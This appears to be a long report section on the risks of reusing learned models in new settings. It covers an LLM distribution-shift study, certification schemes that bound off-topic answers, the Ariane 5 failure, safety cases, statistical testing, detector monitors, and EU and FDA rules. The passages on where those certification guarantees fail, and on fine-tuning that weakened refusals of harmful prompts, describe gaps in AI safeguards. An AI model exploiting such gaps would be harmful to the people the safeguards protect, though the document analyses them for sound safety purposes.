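| What differed | Combinations | Similarity of prompts | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
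|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The similarity measure, MAUVE, is near 1 when two sets of prompts are alike, and random samples of the same data scored 0.96.

Seegmiller and Preum summarise the results as a "73% average loss", which means that the models lost 73% of comparisons on average, not that their performance fell by 73%. A model as good as the oracle would still lose nearly half of its comparisons, and a losing answer may be usable.

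On this reading, the effect of time was modest, though it tended to grow with the delay. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won about 30%. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more detailed formatting instructions.

The results for user groups and places are far more one-sided. Models had a strong advantage on prompts from their own group. Better training data in some groups can't explain this, because every pair of groups was compared in both directions. If California's data were simply better than Tokyo's, the California model would beat the Tokyo oracle, but such results almost never occurred.

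Part of this advantage may come from heavy users, who often sent the same template repeatedly with small changes, so an oracle could have learned from near-copies of the test prompts. In the tests over time, both models had learned from the earlier months, which probably explains why the gap was smaller there, even though prompts differed more between time periods than between user groups. The regions also differed in language, and one of the Paris examples is in French despite the restriction to English.

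Similarity scores are therefore a poor predictor of how much a model will lose. Prompts were more similar between user groups than in either of the other two comparisons, but there were almost as many losses as between places, where the prompts had hardly anything in common. A monitoring system that raised an alarm only at low similarity would have missed most of the losses between user groups.

The prompts were general, so the percentages don't apply to medicine or law. But Seegmiller and Preum give medical dialogue as an example of a small model serving a particular group of people. A legal assistant fine-tuned on lawyers' questions would face a similar change if its owner opened it to tenants, who would describe a broken boiler without naming the relevant law.

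### Certifying that a model stays on topic

Adopters can't test every prompt that new users might write. For models with a narrow job, *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a mathematical guarantee, called domain certification, that limits the probability of an answer outside the model's field, whatever the prompt.

Their method, VALID, compares the model with a second one, called the guide, which has learned only from text in the intended field. When a user enters a prompt x, the system works as follows:

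1. The main model proposes an answer y, which it had a probability L(y | x) of producing.
2. The guide, which doesn't see the prompt, calculates G(y), the probability that it would have produced the same text.
3. The system gives the answer only if L(y | x) ≤ c · G(y), where c is an allowance that grows with the length of the answer.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in all, and then refuses.

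An answer that fails the check never reaches the user. One that passes had a probability of at most c · G(y) on each attempt, so

chance of giving answer y ≤ T · c · G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so even a user who finds a prompt that makes the main model almost certain to go off topic can't raise the chance above this limit.

Suppose a clinic's assistant has c = 10¹⁵ and one attempt (again with invented numbers). The main model generates an answer about fasting before a blood test, to which it assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶. The guide was trained on many such sentences and assigns the answer 10⁻¹⁸. The ratio is 10¹², below the allowance of 10¹⁵, so the answer is accepted. The guide assigns only 10⁻⁶⁰ to an answer of the same length about picking locks, so the assistant's chance of giving that answer is at most 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁶⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁵.

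This limit applies to one exact text, but there are a great many ways to explain lock-picking. The combined limit for all off-topic answers of that length is c times the total probability that the guide assigns them. With this allowance, the combined limit is informative only if that total is below 10⁻¹⁵. A smaller allowance gives a stronger guarantee but makes the system reject more good answers.

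The result thus depends on how well the guide distinguishes text in the field from other text. According to *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), VALID's guide generalises poorly because it is trained from scratch on limited data. If that data lacks a certain way of explaining a blood test, the guide may give a correct explanation such a low probability that the system refuses to show it.

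Zhang and colleagues' method, PRISM, uses a pretrained language model as the guide. Pretraining exposes the guide to many more ways of phrasing a medical answer, but also to off-topic subjects such as locks. They therefore fine-tune it contrastively, training it on acceptable and unacceptable text together so that it learns to separate the two. They tried several versions of this training, and two of them, PRISM-BC and PRISM-GA, rejected off-topic text better than earlier methods and gave tighter limits across eight kinds of data.

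New users don't weaken either guarantee, since the limit holds for every prompt, but they may get more refusals. If the guide was trained on text written for doctors, it may assign a low probability to the plain wording that a patient needs.

Neither method checks whether an answer is correct. "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "take 50 mg twice a day" are both medical sentences, and a guide may assign them about the same probability. If the right dose is 5 mg, the second answer could be fatal, but the system would allow both. A legal assistant could likewise cite a repealed law in flawless legal language.

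Many harmful answers are also on topic. If someone asks a medical assistant which symptoms to fake to get an opioid prescription, a helpful reply would be ordinary medical text. Domain certification would therefore do little to stop a fine-tuned model that has begun to answer such questions, even though this is one of the changes that medical safety tests are meant to detect.

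## Testing a component again before reuse

Reused software can fail in a new setting even if none of it was learned from data. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board, chaired by Lions, traced the loss to guidance software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4 (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

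The software ran in a unit that measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. One variable depended on horizontal velocity, and the software converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the variable exceeded the limit and the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

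The faulty calculation had no purpose after lift-off. It aligned the unit on the ground, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the crew could restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 5 had a different countdown, so it didn't need this feature. The engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

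### What a good service record proves

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause an overflow and added protection for four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about Ariane 4, whose early trajectory could not push the variable past the limit. Because this part of the software was bound to work on Ariane 4, even many more successful flights would not have shown whether it would work on a faster rocket.

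Engineers could have tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory by putting it on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals, and Lions's board concluded that this would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody ran such a test. Simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the real units, partly because the partners considered the units already qualified. The board accepted the technical reasons for using models but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

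A service record is still useful for finding faults that don't depend on the setting, such as a crash after a month of running. For other faults, its value depends on how closely the old conditions match the new ones, and on whether anyone would have noticed a failure. A warehouse may have used a person detector for three years without an accident because workers stepped out of the way whenever it missed them.

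An engineer could have found the Ariane 5 problem on paper by comparing the planned trajectory with the 16-bit limit. A learned component has no such number to look up. Its training images give some idea of where it will work, but not of how different new images can be before it fails. The Ariane units also reported a failure when they reached their limit, whereas a detector that misses a worker may return the same empty result as it would for an empty room.

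### Which parts of a safety case can move

Engineers often justify trusting a system with a safety case, which is an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specified use in a specified environment. Its claims rest on evidence, such as test reports, and on assumptions. If a change in the environment makes an assumption false, every claim that depends on it is no longer justified.

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes that when developers retrain a model already in use, they redo only the parts of its safety case that the change affects. Current practice would require a complete new assessment, because even a small change in the training data can affect the model unpredictably. The idea of a partial reassessment comes from transfer learning, in which developers freeze most of a network and retrain only some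 of its layers.

Their process has three stages:

1. Developers build the component, its safety case and a set of monitors. They choose the monitors by asking which changes would invalidate the case. A speech recogniser trained on adult voices, for example, needs a monitor that detects other voices.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or someone wants to change the model, people who understand the safety case assess the effect. They may find that restricting how the system is used is enough.
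3. If the model needs retraining, the developers choose a method that leaves as much of the safety case intact as possible. They redo the affected parts and update the monitors.

The original safety case follows AMLAS, an earlier York method with six stages. Picardi and colleagues wrote about models that stay in the same system, but a component that moves raises the same question of what to redo. Suppose a company has a detector that stops automated trucks in a warehouse when people are near, and wants to use it in a foundry to stop a crane that carries molten metal. The safety case might divide as follows:

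| AMLAS stage | Can carry over | Needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Description of the component | Hazards of the crane and the foundry |
| 2. Requirements | Method of deriving them | Required recall, range and response time |
| 3. Data | Evidence that the old labels are correct | Evidence that the images represent the foundry |
| 4. Training | Record of how the model was trained | Reasons why it suits the foundry, and a record of any fine-tuning |
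| 5. Verification | Test software and procedures | Test results |
| 6. Deployment | Evidence that the software runs reliably on the same computer | Camera positions, link to the crane, monitors |

A detector moved from a slow truck to a crane has to meet different requirements. The truck can stop within a short distance, but a crane that stops abruptly may swing its load. The detector therefore has to find people earlier, while they are further away and look smaller in the image.

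Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, distinguishes four properties of data: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Accuracy means that the labels are correct, so evidence of it stays valid when the images are used elsewhere. The other three depend on the new use. For example, ten thousand correctly labelled warehouse images may be complete for the warehouse but incomplete for a foundry, because they show nobody in the heat-reflecting coat and face shield that a foundry worker wears.

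The company can reuse mainly procedures and records of past work. Almost every claim about how well the detector finds people needs new evidence. The company does not have to write new test software or check old labels again, but it still has to collect and label foundry images.

Picardi and colleagues suggest that old data and the frozen parts of a model may not need new assurance work. That is reasonable for checking that the frozen layers contain no programming errors, but doubtful for testing how they behave, because the same layers receive different images in the foundry. Sharma and Tapadiva's blood-cell encoders also stayed frozen, yet they did much worse on other datasets.

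The York group acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that developers retrain in steps. There is also no guidance on when to gather new data, when to relabel old data and when to restrict use. In the foundry, the safest start might be to keep the floor clear whenever the crane carries metal, and to use the detector only when the crane is empty. The company could remove this restriction later if tests showed that the detector was good enough.

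### How many trials are enough

Suppose the foundry requires the detector to find at least 99% of people. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual standard of 95% confidence asks for enough trials that a detector with an unacceptable miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This approximation is the rule of thumb for a test with no misses. For a miss rate of 1%, it gives about 300 trials, close to the exact figure of 299.

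A test that allows no misses will also reject many good detectors. Allowing one or two makes this less likely but takes more trials. The table shows how often a detector would pass if its true recall were 99.9%, both in one condition and in all of 12 separately tested conditions:

| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Passes one condition | Passes all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 3% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 36% |
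| 2 | 628 | 97% | 73% |

Twelve conditions is a modest number, enough to cover, for example, four kinds of clothing under three kinds of lighting. If the company allows two misses in each condition, it needs 7,536 trials in total, and a detector ten times better than required would still fail the test more than a quarter of the time.

Running 300 trials in total, with 25 in each condition, would show only that recall in each condition is above about 89%, even if there were no misses. The 300 successes together would establish 99% recall for that mixture of conditions, but the mixture could change. Combinations of conditions also need their own trials, as the Honda Accord's failure with workwear at night showed.

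Before testing begins, the team has to decide how many misses to allow. Suppose it runs 299 trials, sees one miss, and then adds 174 more to reach the 473 needed when one miss is allowed. A detector with exactly 99% recall can then pass either with no misses in the first 299 trials or with one miss in those and none in the next 174, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

The formula also assumes independent trials. A 12-second clip at 25 frames a second contains 300 frames, but they all show the same person in the same coat and lighting. Even 300 separate approaches may not be independent. If 30 workers make ten approaches each and the detector's success depends entirely on the worker's clothing, the test amounts to 30 trials. If the detector misses no one, the test shows only that it fails on fewer than about 10% of workers.

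Old warehouse trials can contribute only for conditions that also occurred there. If no one in a foundry coat approached during those trials, reweighting the results can't supply that case. In Hawkins's example, people who took no part in development create the verification data. They add images at the extremes of the expected conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Adding these images helps to find weaknesses, but the overall score no longer estimates average performance unless the testers account for the extra hard cases.

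### Why testing can't establish a rate of one in a million

By the same rule, the team could not feasibly run enough trials to show that the photo recogniser met its target of one miss in ten million. Showing even a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials without a miss, or 34 years at ten approaches an hour. If the team retrained the model during that time, the trials would have to start again, since the earlier ones tested a different model.

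A supplier with 1,000 customers could collect three million approaches in 300 hours, but checking every approach for misses would be a huge task. Each site would also contribute only 3,000 trials. For a site where workers dress differently, those trials could show only that the miss rate is below about one in 1,000, not one in a million. The combined total describes the average customer, so a new customer would still have to judge how closely their site resembles the others.

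Engineers can reach very low rates by combining protections. If the detector misses one person in 100 and a separate device fails to respond to one in 10,000, then both miss the same person once in

100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000

cases, provided their failures are independent. The two units on Ariane 5 protected against a broken part in one of them, but not against a fault in the software they shared. Similarly, a second camera with the same detector may help when a pillar blocks the first camera's view, but probably not when the model fails to recognise a coat. A light curtain is a better partner because it doesn't use the person's appearance at all.

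Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, describes the use of statistical testing for safety software as controversial. He points out that the methods of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, don't handle software whose inner workings engineers can't analyse. Statistical testing could in theory fill this gap, but the arithmetic above gives one practical reason for caution. Testing can support a claim of 99% recall in a well-defined condition, but it can't practically support the stricter claims that safety functions often need.

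### Checks without labels

Labelled trials are expensive, so developers also look for warning signs in unlabelled images from the new setting. To detect unfamiliar inputs, a developer can store the features the model computed for its training images. The program then measures the distance from each new image's features to those of, say, the fifth-nearest training image, and flags the new image if the distance is large.

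This could identify many foundry images as unusual without showing whether the detector fails on them. The detector might recognise a worker in front of an unfamiliar furnace, and it can miss a small or partly hidden person in a scene much like its training images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether three such methods could distinguish images in which the detector missed a person from images in which it found everyone. On ordinary photos, the methods' AUC was 0.53 to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

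Another approach is to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If a classifier's average confidence on 1,000 new images is 90%, the simplest estimate is that it got 900 right. This estimate is reliable only if confidence still matches accuracy in the new setting, and for the blood-cell classifiers it did not.

A more careful version uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold. Suppose a classifier was right on 95% of the source images, and 95% of its answers had a confidence above 0.70. If only 80% of its answers in the new setting exceed 0.70, the developer estimates an accuracy of 80%. This can correct for a model that is always somewhat overconfident, but it fails if the model makes new kinds of error with high confidence. A person detector poses a further problem because it scores only the people it finds, so a worker it misses completely may have no score to include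 in the estimate.

Neither approach can detect concept shift, because unlabelled images don't show whether the right answers have changed.

Other sources of information can partly replace labels. Picardi and colleagues give several examples:

- A car's satellite navigation shows that it is on a British motorway, where a 30 mph sign is unlikely, so a detected 30 mph sign is probably an error.
- A pedestrian who vanishes between two video frames, or jumps to an impossible place, probably indicates a fault in the detection system.
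- A moisture sensor can show when fog is thicker than the conditions in which a road-sign classifier works reliably.
- Frequent emergency stops may indicate a problem before anyone gets hurt.

A check for vanishing pedestrians works only if the detector found the person at some point, so it would miss a worker whose clothing made them undetectable throughout. To catch such cases, the foundry could compare the number of people detected on camera with the number who passed through the entrance gate. A persistent shortfall would be a good reason to review the recordings, though some workers might just be out of the cameras' view.

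### A monitor for missed people

Zimmermann and colleagues built a monitor that predicts missed people directly, without treating every unfamiliar image as dangerous. It checks YOLOv8, a widely used detector, using DINO, a general image model. The monitor converts YOLOv8's internal features and DINO's summary of the same image into two lists of 64 numbers each, then computes the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

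The group trained the monitor on everyday photos with people already labelled. If the detector had found everyone in a photo, the photo counted as safe and training pushed the angle between two lists of 64 numbers towards zero; if it had missed anyone, training widened the angle. Two random lists of that length are usually nearly at right angles, so the design should produce a warning by default when an image makes the two lists unrelated.

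In use, the monitor accepts an image only if the cosine is above 0.843. The group chose this threshold to keep false alarms at about 5% on ordinary photos, then used it unchanged on six other kinds of image. The table shows the detector's recall, in percent, among the images that each method accepted:

| Images | No monitor | Distance to nearest images | New monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 64.3 | 65.1 | 84.5 |
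| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Handmade figures | 31.5 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 32.7 | 29.5 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| Average of all six changed kinds | 29.1 | 32.8 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photos, the monitor cut the share of people the detector missed in accepted images from 35.7% to 15.5%. In bad weather, the most relevant change for a workplace, it cut that share only from 33.9% to 28.6%. Across the six changed kinds of image, the detector still missed about two-thirds of the people in accepted images. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for both ordinary and new kinds of image, but its results support this only for ordinary photos.

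On ordinary photos, the new monitor also has an advantage over most of the older methods because, unlike them, it learned from labelled examples of the detector's failures. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the monitor with a simpler network trained on the same labels but using only DINO's summaries. That network reached 69.1% on ordinary photos, so the labels alone don't explain the improvement. On the changed images it averaged 30.0%, hardly better than having no monitor.

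The monitor rejects the image but doesn't locate the people the detector missed, so something else has to respond, for example by stopping the crane or calling an operator. The 5% covers only alarms on images where the detector found everyone, so a detector that often misses people would cause many more stops. Running two image models also takes extra computing time, and the group has not yet studied the delay.

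A foundry would also have to validate the monitor, which is itself a pretrained component. It learned what the detector's failures look like in everyday photos, and failures caused by glare from molten metal may look different. To find out before using the monitor, the foundry would need images from its own site with the missed workers labelled, even though the monitor can work without labels once in use.

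### What technical standards ask

The simplest rule comes from *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution. The rule is to use a system only in environments and contexts where someone has validated it. The warehouse tests alone would not satisfy this rule for the company in the example. Someone still has to judge how different a place can be before it counts as a new environment.

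ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), applies a general risk management process to AI, with annexes on common sources of risk and the stages of a system's life. The process includes defining the external and internal context before assessing risks. A company that followed it for the foundry would have to describe the new context first, which would at least reveal the difference in clothing and hazards.

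*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report on safety functions, warns that a model is incorrect if its training data leave out important cases, and that further data can bias it towards common situations at the expense of rare but critical ones. It also advises paying particular attention to whether a safety function that uses AI is good enough for its intended environment. As a technical report, it gives guidance, not requirements, although Ladkin notes that courts may treat such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

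Ladkin's main criticism is that TR 5469 describes AI in a way that doesn't fit some systems already in use. The report divides an AI system into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses that knowledge to produce an output such as a prediction. According to the report, engineers can often assess the algorithm with existing methods, much as they would ordinary software. Ladkin's counterexample is a NASA research aircraft in which a neural network helped to steer so that the pilot could keep normal control after damage. The network was part of the controller and directly affected commands to the control surfaces, rather than storing knowledge for ordinary software to use.

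The robot models that predict movement commands from camera images seem to raise the same problem. A person detector fits the report's description better, because conventional software can use its output to determine whether to stop the crane.

Ladkin also objects that the report never defines "model" or "algorithm". The published edition does define an AI model, as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something. This definition is broad enough to include a street map. The edition's own list of terms does not define "algorithm".

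For systems that do fit the description, Ladkin thinks engineers need to know which queries the rest of the system will send to the model, and whether they can argue that its outputs for those queries are accurate. This is a useful test for reuse. The foundry uses the same detection model as the warehouse, but the crane's software relies on it to detect people in different clothes and at different distances.

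TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 that will set requirements, is in preparation. Nemko, a certification company, describes TR 5469 as a foundation for the new document. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

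Road vehicles already have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It includes a section on retraining a model, validating and approving it again, and putting it back into use. ISO's draft from the same year lists sections on unfamiliar data, changes in data distribution and transfer learning. But the published document states that AI has too many uses, and is changing too fast, to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. It calls for each project to build its own safety argument instead.

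Hawkins's example shows how such an argument might deal with reuse. Developers need a system that recognises traffic signs on British roads. They start with a detector from an autonomous truck and train it further on about 52,000 images from Germany. ISO/PAS 8800 requires them, among other things, to define the range of inputs, trace the data requirements to the safety requirements, and report any part of the input range where the system falls short. One safety requirement in the example is that the system must detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.

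The developers check the German images against the British requirements. The camera is different, but its performance is comparable and the resolution is the same. They remove signs that don't apply in Britain and add synthetic images of heavy rain, which is too rare in the data. A real project would also have to look for British signs that Germany lacks and collect images of them.

Hawkins justifies starting from the truck's detector by saying that the driving scenes are similar enough for both vehicles. The example doesn't measure this similarity, but the safety argument doesn't depend on it much, because the old weights are only a starting point for training and the finished model has to pass its own tests on separate data. If the scenes were less similar than expected, the developers would probably lose training time, and the tests should show whether the model was still good enough.

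## What the law requires when the purpose changes

Suppose a maker of packaging machines buys software that finds people in photo albums. Without changing the software, the firm mounts a camera above a machine and makes the machine stop whenever the software finds someone near the moving parts. In the European Union, the firm must show that the machine is safe before selling it, but it is less clear whether an outside body must check the evidence. If a customer later moves the machine to a workplace where people dress differently, product law may require no new check.

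A machine with a learned protective stop was due to fall under two EU laws. The Machinery Regulation covers machines with or without AI. The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that protects people in certain products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. Instead, the European Commission has to write matching AI requirements into machinery law.

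Lifts stayed in the other group. If the firm also built lifts and used the same software to keep the doors from closing on people, the AI Act's rules on reuse would cover the lift but not the packaging machine.

### When a buyer becomes the provider

Under the AI Act, a provider is roughly anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. The system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, including the "specific context and conditions of use". The album company's intended purpose is sorting photos, which isn't high-risk.

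Under *Article 25*, another firm takes on a provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The lift maker does the last of these without changing any code. According to *Recital 128* of the Act, a system with a new purpose should count as a new system and undergo a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the legal requirements.

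The lift maker must then meet Article 10 of the Act, which requires the training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. Album photos probably include few people seen from above a lift door, and fewer still in a wheelchair or behind a large box. The lift maker didn't train the software, so it can't show what the training data contained unless the album company tells it.

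Under Article 43, the assessment follows the procedure in lift law, with the AI requirements added. Retraining the software after approval requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". This is a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance are not substantial modifications.

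### What the first provider owes

The album company is not responsible for the lift, but the 2026 amendments specify what help it must give. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing and validation. A provider that neglects these duties now risks a fine.

However, the company owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that sells photo software has little to gain from helping lift makers, so it has good reason to include this restriction in its terms. The lift maker would still have all of a provider's duties, but not the information it needs to fulfil them. It could try to buy the information or choose a supplier that wants lift makers as customers.

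A firm that builds its own high-risk system around a bought model must agree in writing with the supplier on what information and access it will get. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Someone who downloads a free person detector may therefore have only its model card to rely on.

None of these duties apply yet. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts. If the firm lawfully sells one lift of a given type before August 2028, it can go on selling identical lifts without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Each of those lifts could go into a building whose users differ from those in the original tests.

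### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The firm might instead start from a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, and fine-tune it to find people. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the firm would become the provider of the modified model if the fine-tuning used more than about a third of the computing power that went into training the original, though this threshold is only indicative. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The firm's duties as provider would cover only the modification, for example documenting the data it added.

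Suppose the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words and images), and the firm fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million. For the same model, the computing power used is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens. That is 50,000 times as many as the firm uses.

Very few adopters will reach this threshold, and it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on harmless customer messages, for example, made some chat models firmly refuse far fewer harmful prompts. The Commission presumably set the threshold at a third of the original computing power because that is easy to state and developers can apply it without arguing about behaviour. The threshold also doesn't determine who is responsible for the finished system. If the firm puts its fine-tuned model in a lift door, the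 firm is the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing power it used.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

For the packaging machine, the main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, to assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether this requirement covers the album software, which stopped learning before the firm bought it.

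DGUV Test, which tests products for Germany's accident insurers, distinguishes systems whose behaviour is fixed after development from those that keep learning in use. In ordinary language, only the second kind evolves. Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, quotes a recital that supports this reading by exempting software that can neither learn nor evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. But a trained detector doesn't fit that description well either, because nobody programmed its rules for recognising a person. His slides place many possible systems between the two extremes and suggest that an official guide might settle the question.

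The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* uses a broader working definition that includes models trained before use. One of its examples is a safety camera that detects people around robots. The institute sells these examinations, so it benefits from a broad definition. But two of its reasons for outside assessment, dependence on data and opacity, apply as much to frozen models as to ones that keep learning.

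The Commission's guide has not settled the matter, and it won't be binding in any case. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated in November 2026, the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions.

The answer also depends on how the firm sells the protective stop. The regulation has a separate entry for protective devices that detect people, but it seems to cover only devices sold on their own. The possible outcomes are:

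| How the firm sells the stop | If "self-evolving" includes frozen models | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate device | Notified body | Firm may assess it itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements; otherwise notified body |
| Built into its own machine | Notified body, for the detection system only | Firm assesses it itself, unless the machine is on the list for another reason |

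European harmonised standards, which the law accepts as evidence of compliance, may not help the seller of a separate device much at first. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements, especially on AI and cybersecurity.

In the bottom right case, the firm could put album software in charge of a protective stop and certify the machine itself. It would still have to do a risk assessment and make sure that people can't reach parts while they are moving. The regulation also requires designers to take account of the constraints that protective equipment places on operators. That rule was probably written for problems like pressing small buttons in thick gloves, but a firm would struggle to argue that a stop complies if it fails to detect a worker in a face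 shield. However, someone would first have to notice the problem, and no outsider would have checked the machine for it.

The word "self-evolving" also affects which AI requirements will apply. The Commission must add rules to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements on data, accuracy, monitoring and other matters, and these rules must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. A product's safety component is in that class only if the product needs third-party assessment. If frozen models don't count as self-evolving, a stop built into an otherwise unlisted machine would probably be subject to neither assessment by a notified body nor the new rules on data.

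Article 25 isn't one of the articles that the Commission has to reflect. The album company would therefore have no duty under the AI Act to tell the machine maker about known failures in its software, even though it might have to tell the lift maker about the same failures.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

Now suppose the firm uses the software in a motorised X-ray stand, so that the arm stops before it hits a patient or a nurse. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the stand as a medical device. The maker of a moderate-risk device already on the market generally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. Retraining could easily count as the first kind, so a maker that retrained its model every few months might need a new clearance each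 time.

Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

- A description of each planned change.
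- A protocol for making and testing the changes. It covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update.
- An assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, including how they might affect one another.

The protocol has to set the test data, the measures of performance, the statistical methods and the pass mark before the maker knows the results. For the X-ray stand, the plan might allow retraining on images of patients under blankets and staff in lead aprons. It could require each new version to find 99% of people in each group, on images kept out of training, and to do no worse than the old version on everyone else. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version.

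The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. A plan for the X-ray stand couldn't authorise the same software to control a surgical robot. No plan could have covered the original move from photo albums either, because the album software was not a medical device.

A plan can cover adapting a device to each hospital. Under the guidance, the maker should say whether a change will be the same on all devices or differ between sites or patients. But each local version needs test data from its own hospital, and a small hospital may have too few cases, as some would for retraining the sepsis model. The plan also covers only the changes it describes, so the FDA's authorisation of it doesn't extend to a model that a hospital's own engineers retrain in a way the maker didn't foresee.

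Since February 2026, the FDA's general quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for makers of medical devices. Under that standard, makers must review and verify design changes before using them, and validate them where appropriate. This applies even to changes too small to need a new clearance. But shipping an unchanged X-ray stand to another hospital is not a design change.

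### What triggers a new assessment

These regimes treat a new purpose and a changed model quite differently, but they have the same answer for a new site:

| Regime | New purpose | Changed model | New site, with the same model and stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, if the system becomes high-risk or the change alters the purpose already assessed | Yes, if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | No |
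| Guidelines on general-purpose models | No | New provider duties if the change takes over a third of the original computing power | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Not by itself | Only if the change meets a narrow definition | No |
| FDA | Yes, for a major change in intended use | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it | No |

The Machinery Regulation has the narrowest definition of a substantial modification. Someone must change the machine physically or digitally after it has gone on sale, in a way that its manufacturer did not plan. The change must create a hazard or increase a risk, and it must require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A business that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Moving an unmodified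 machine to a new site doesn't meet the first condition, even if people there dress differently.

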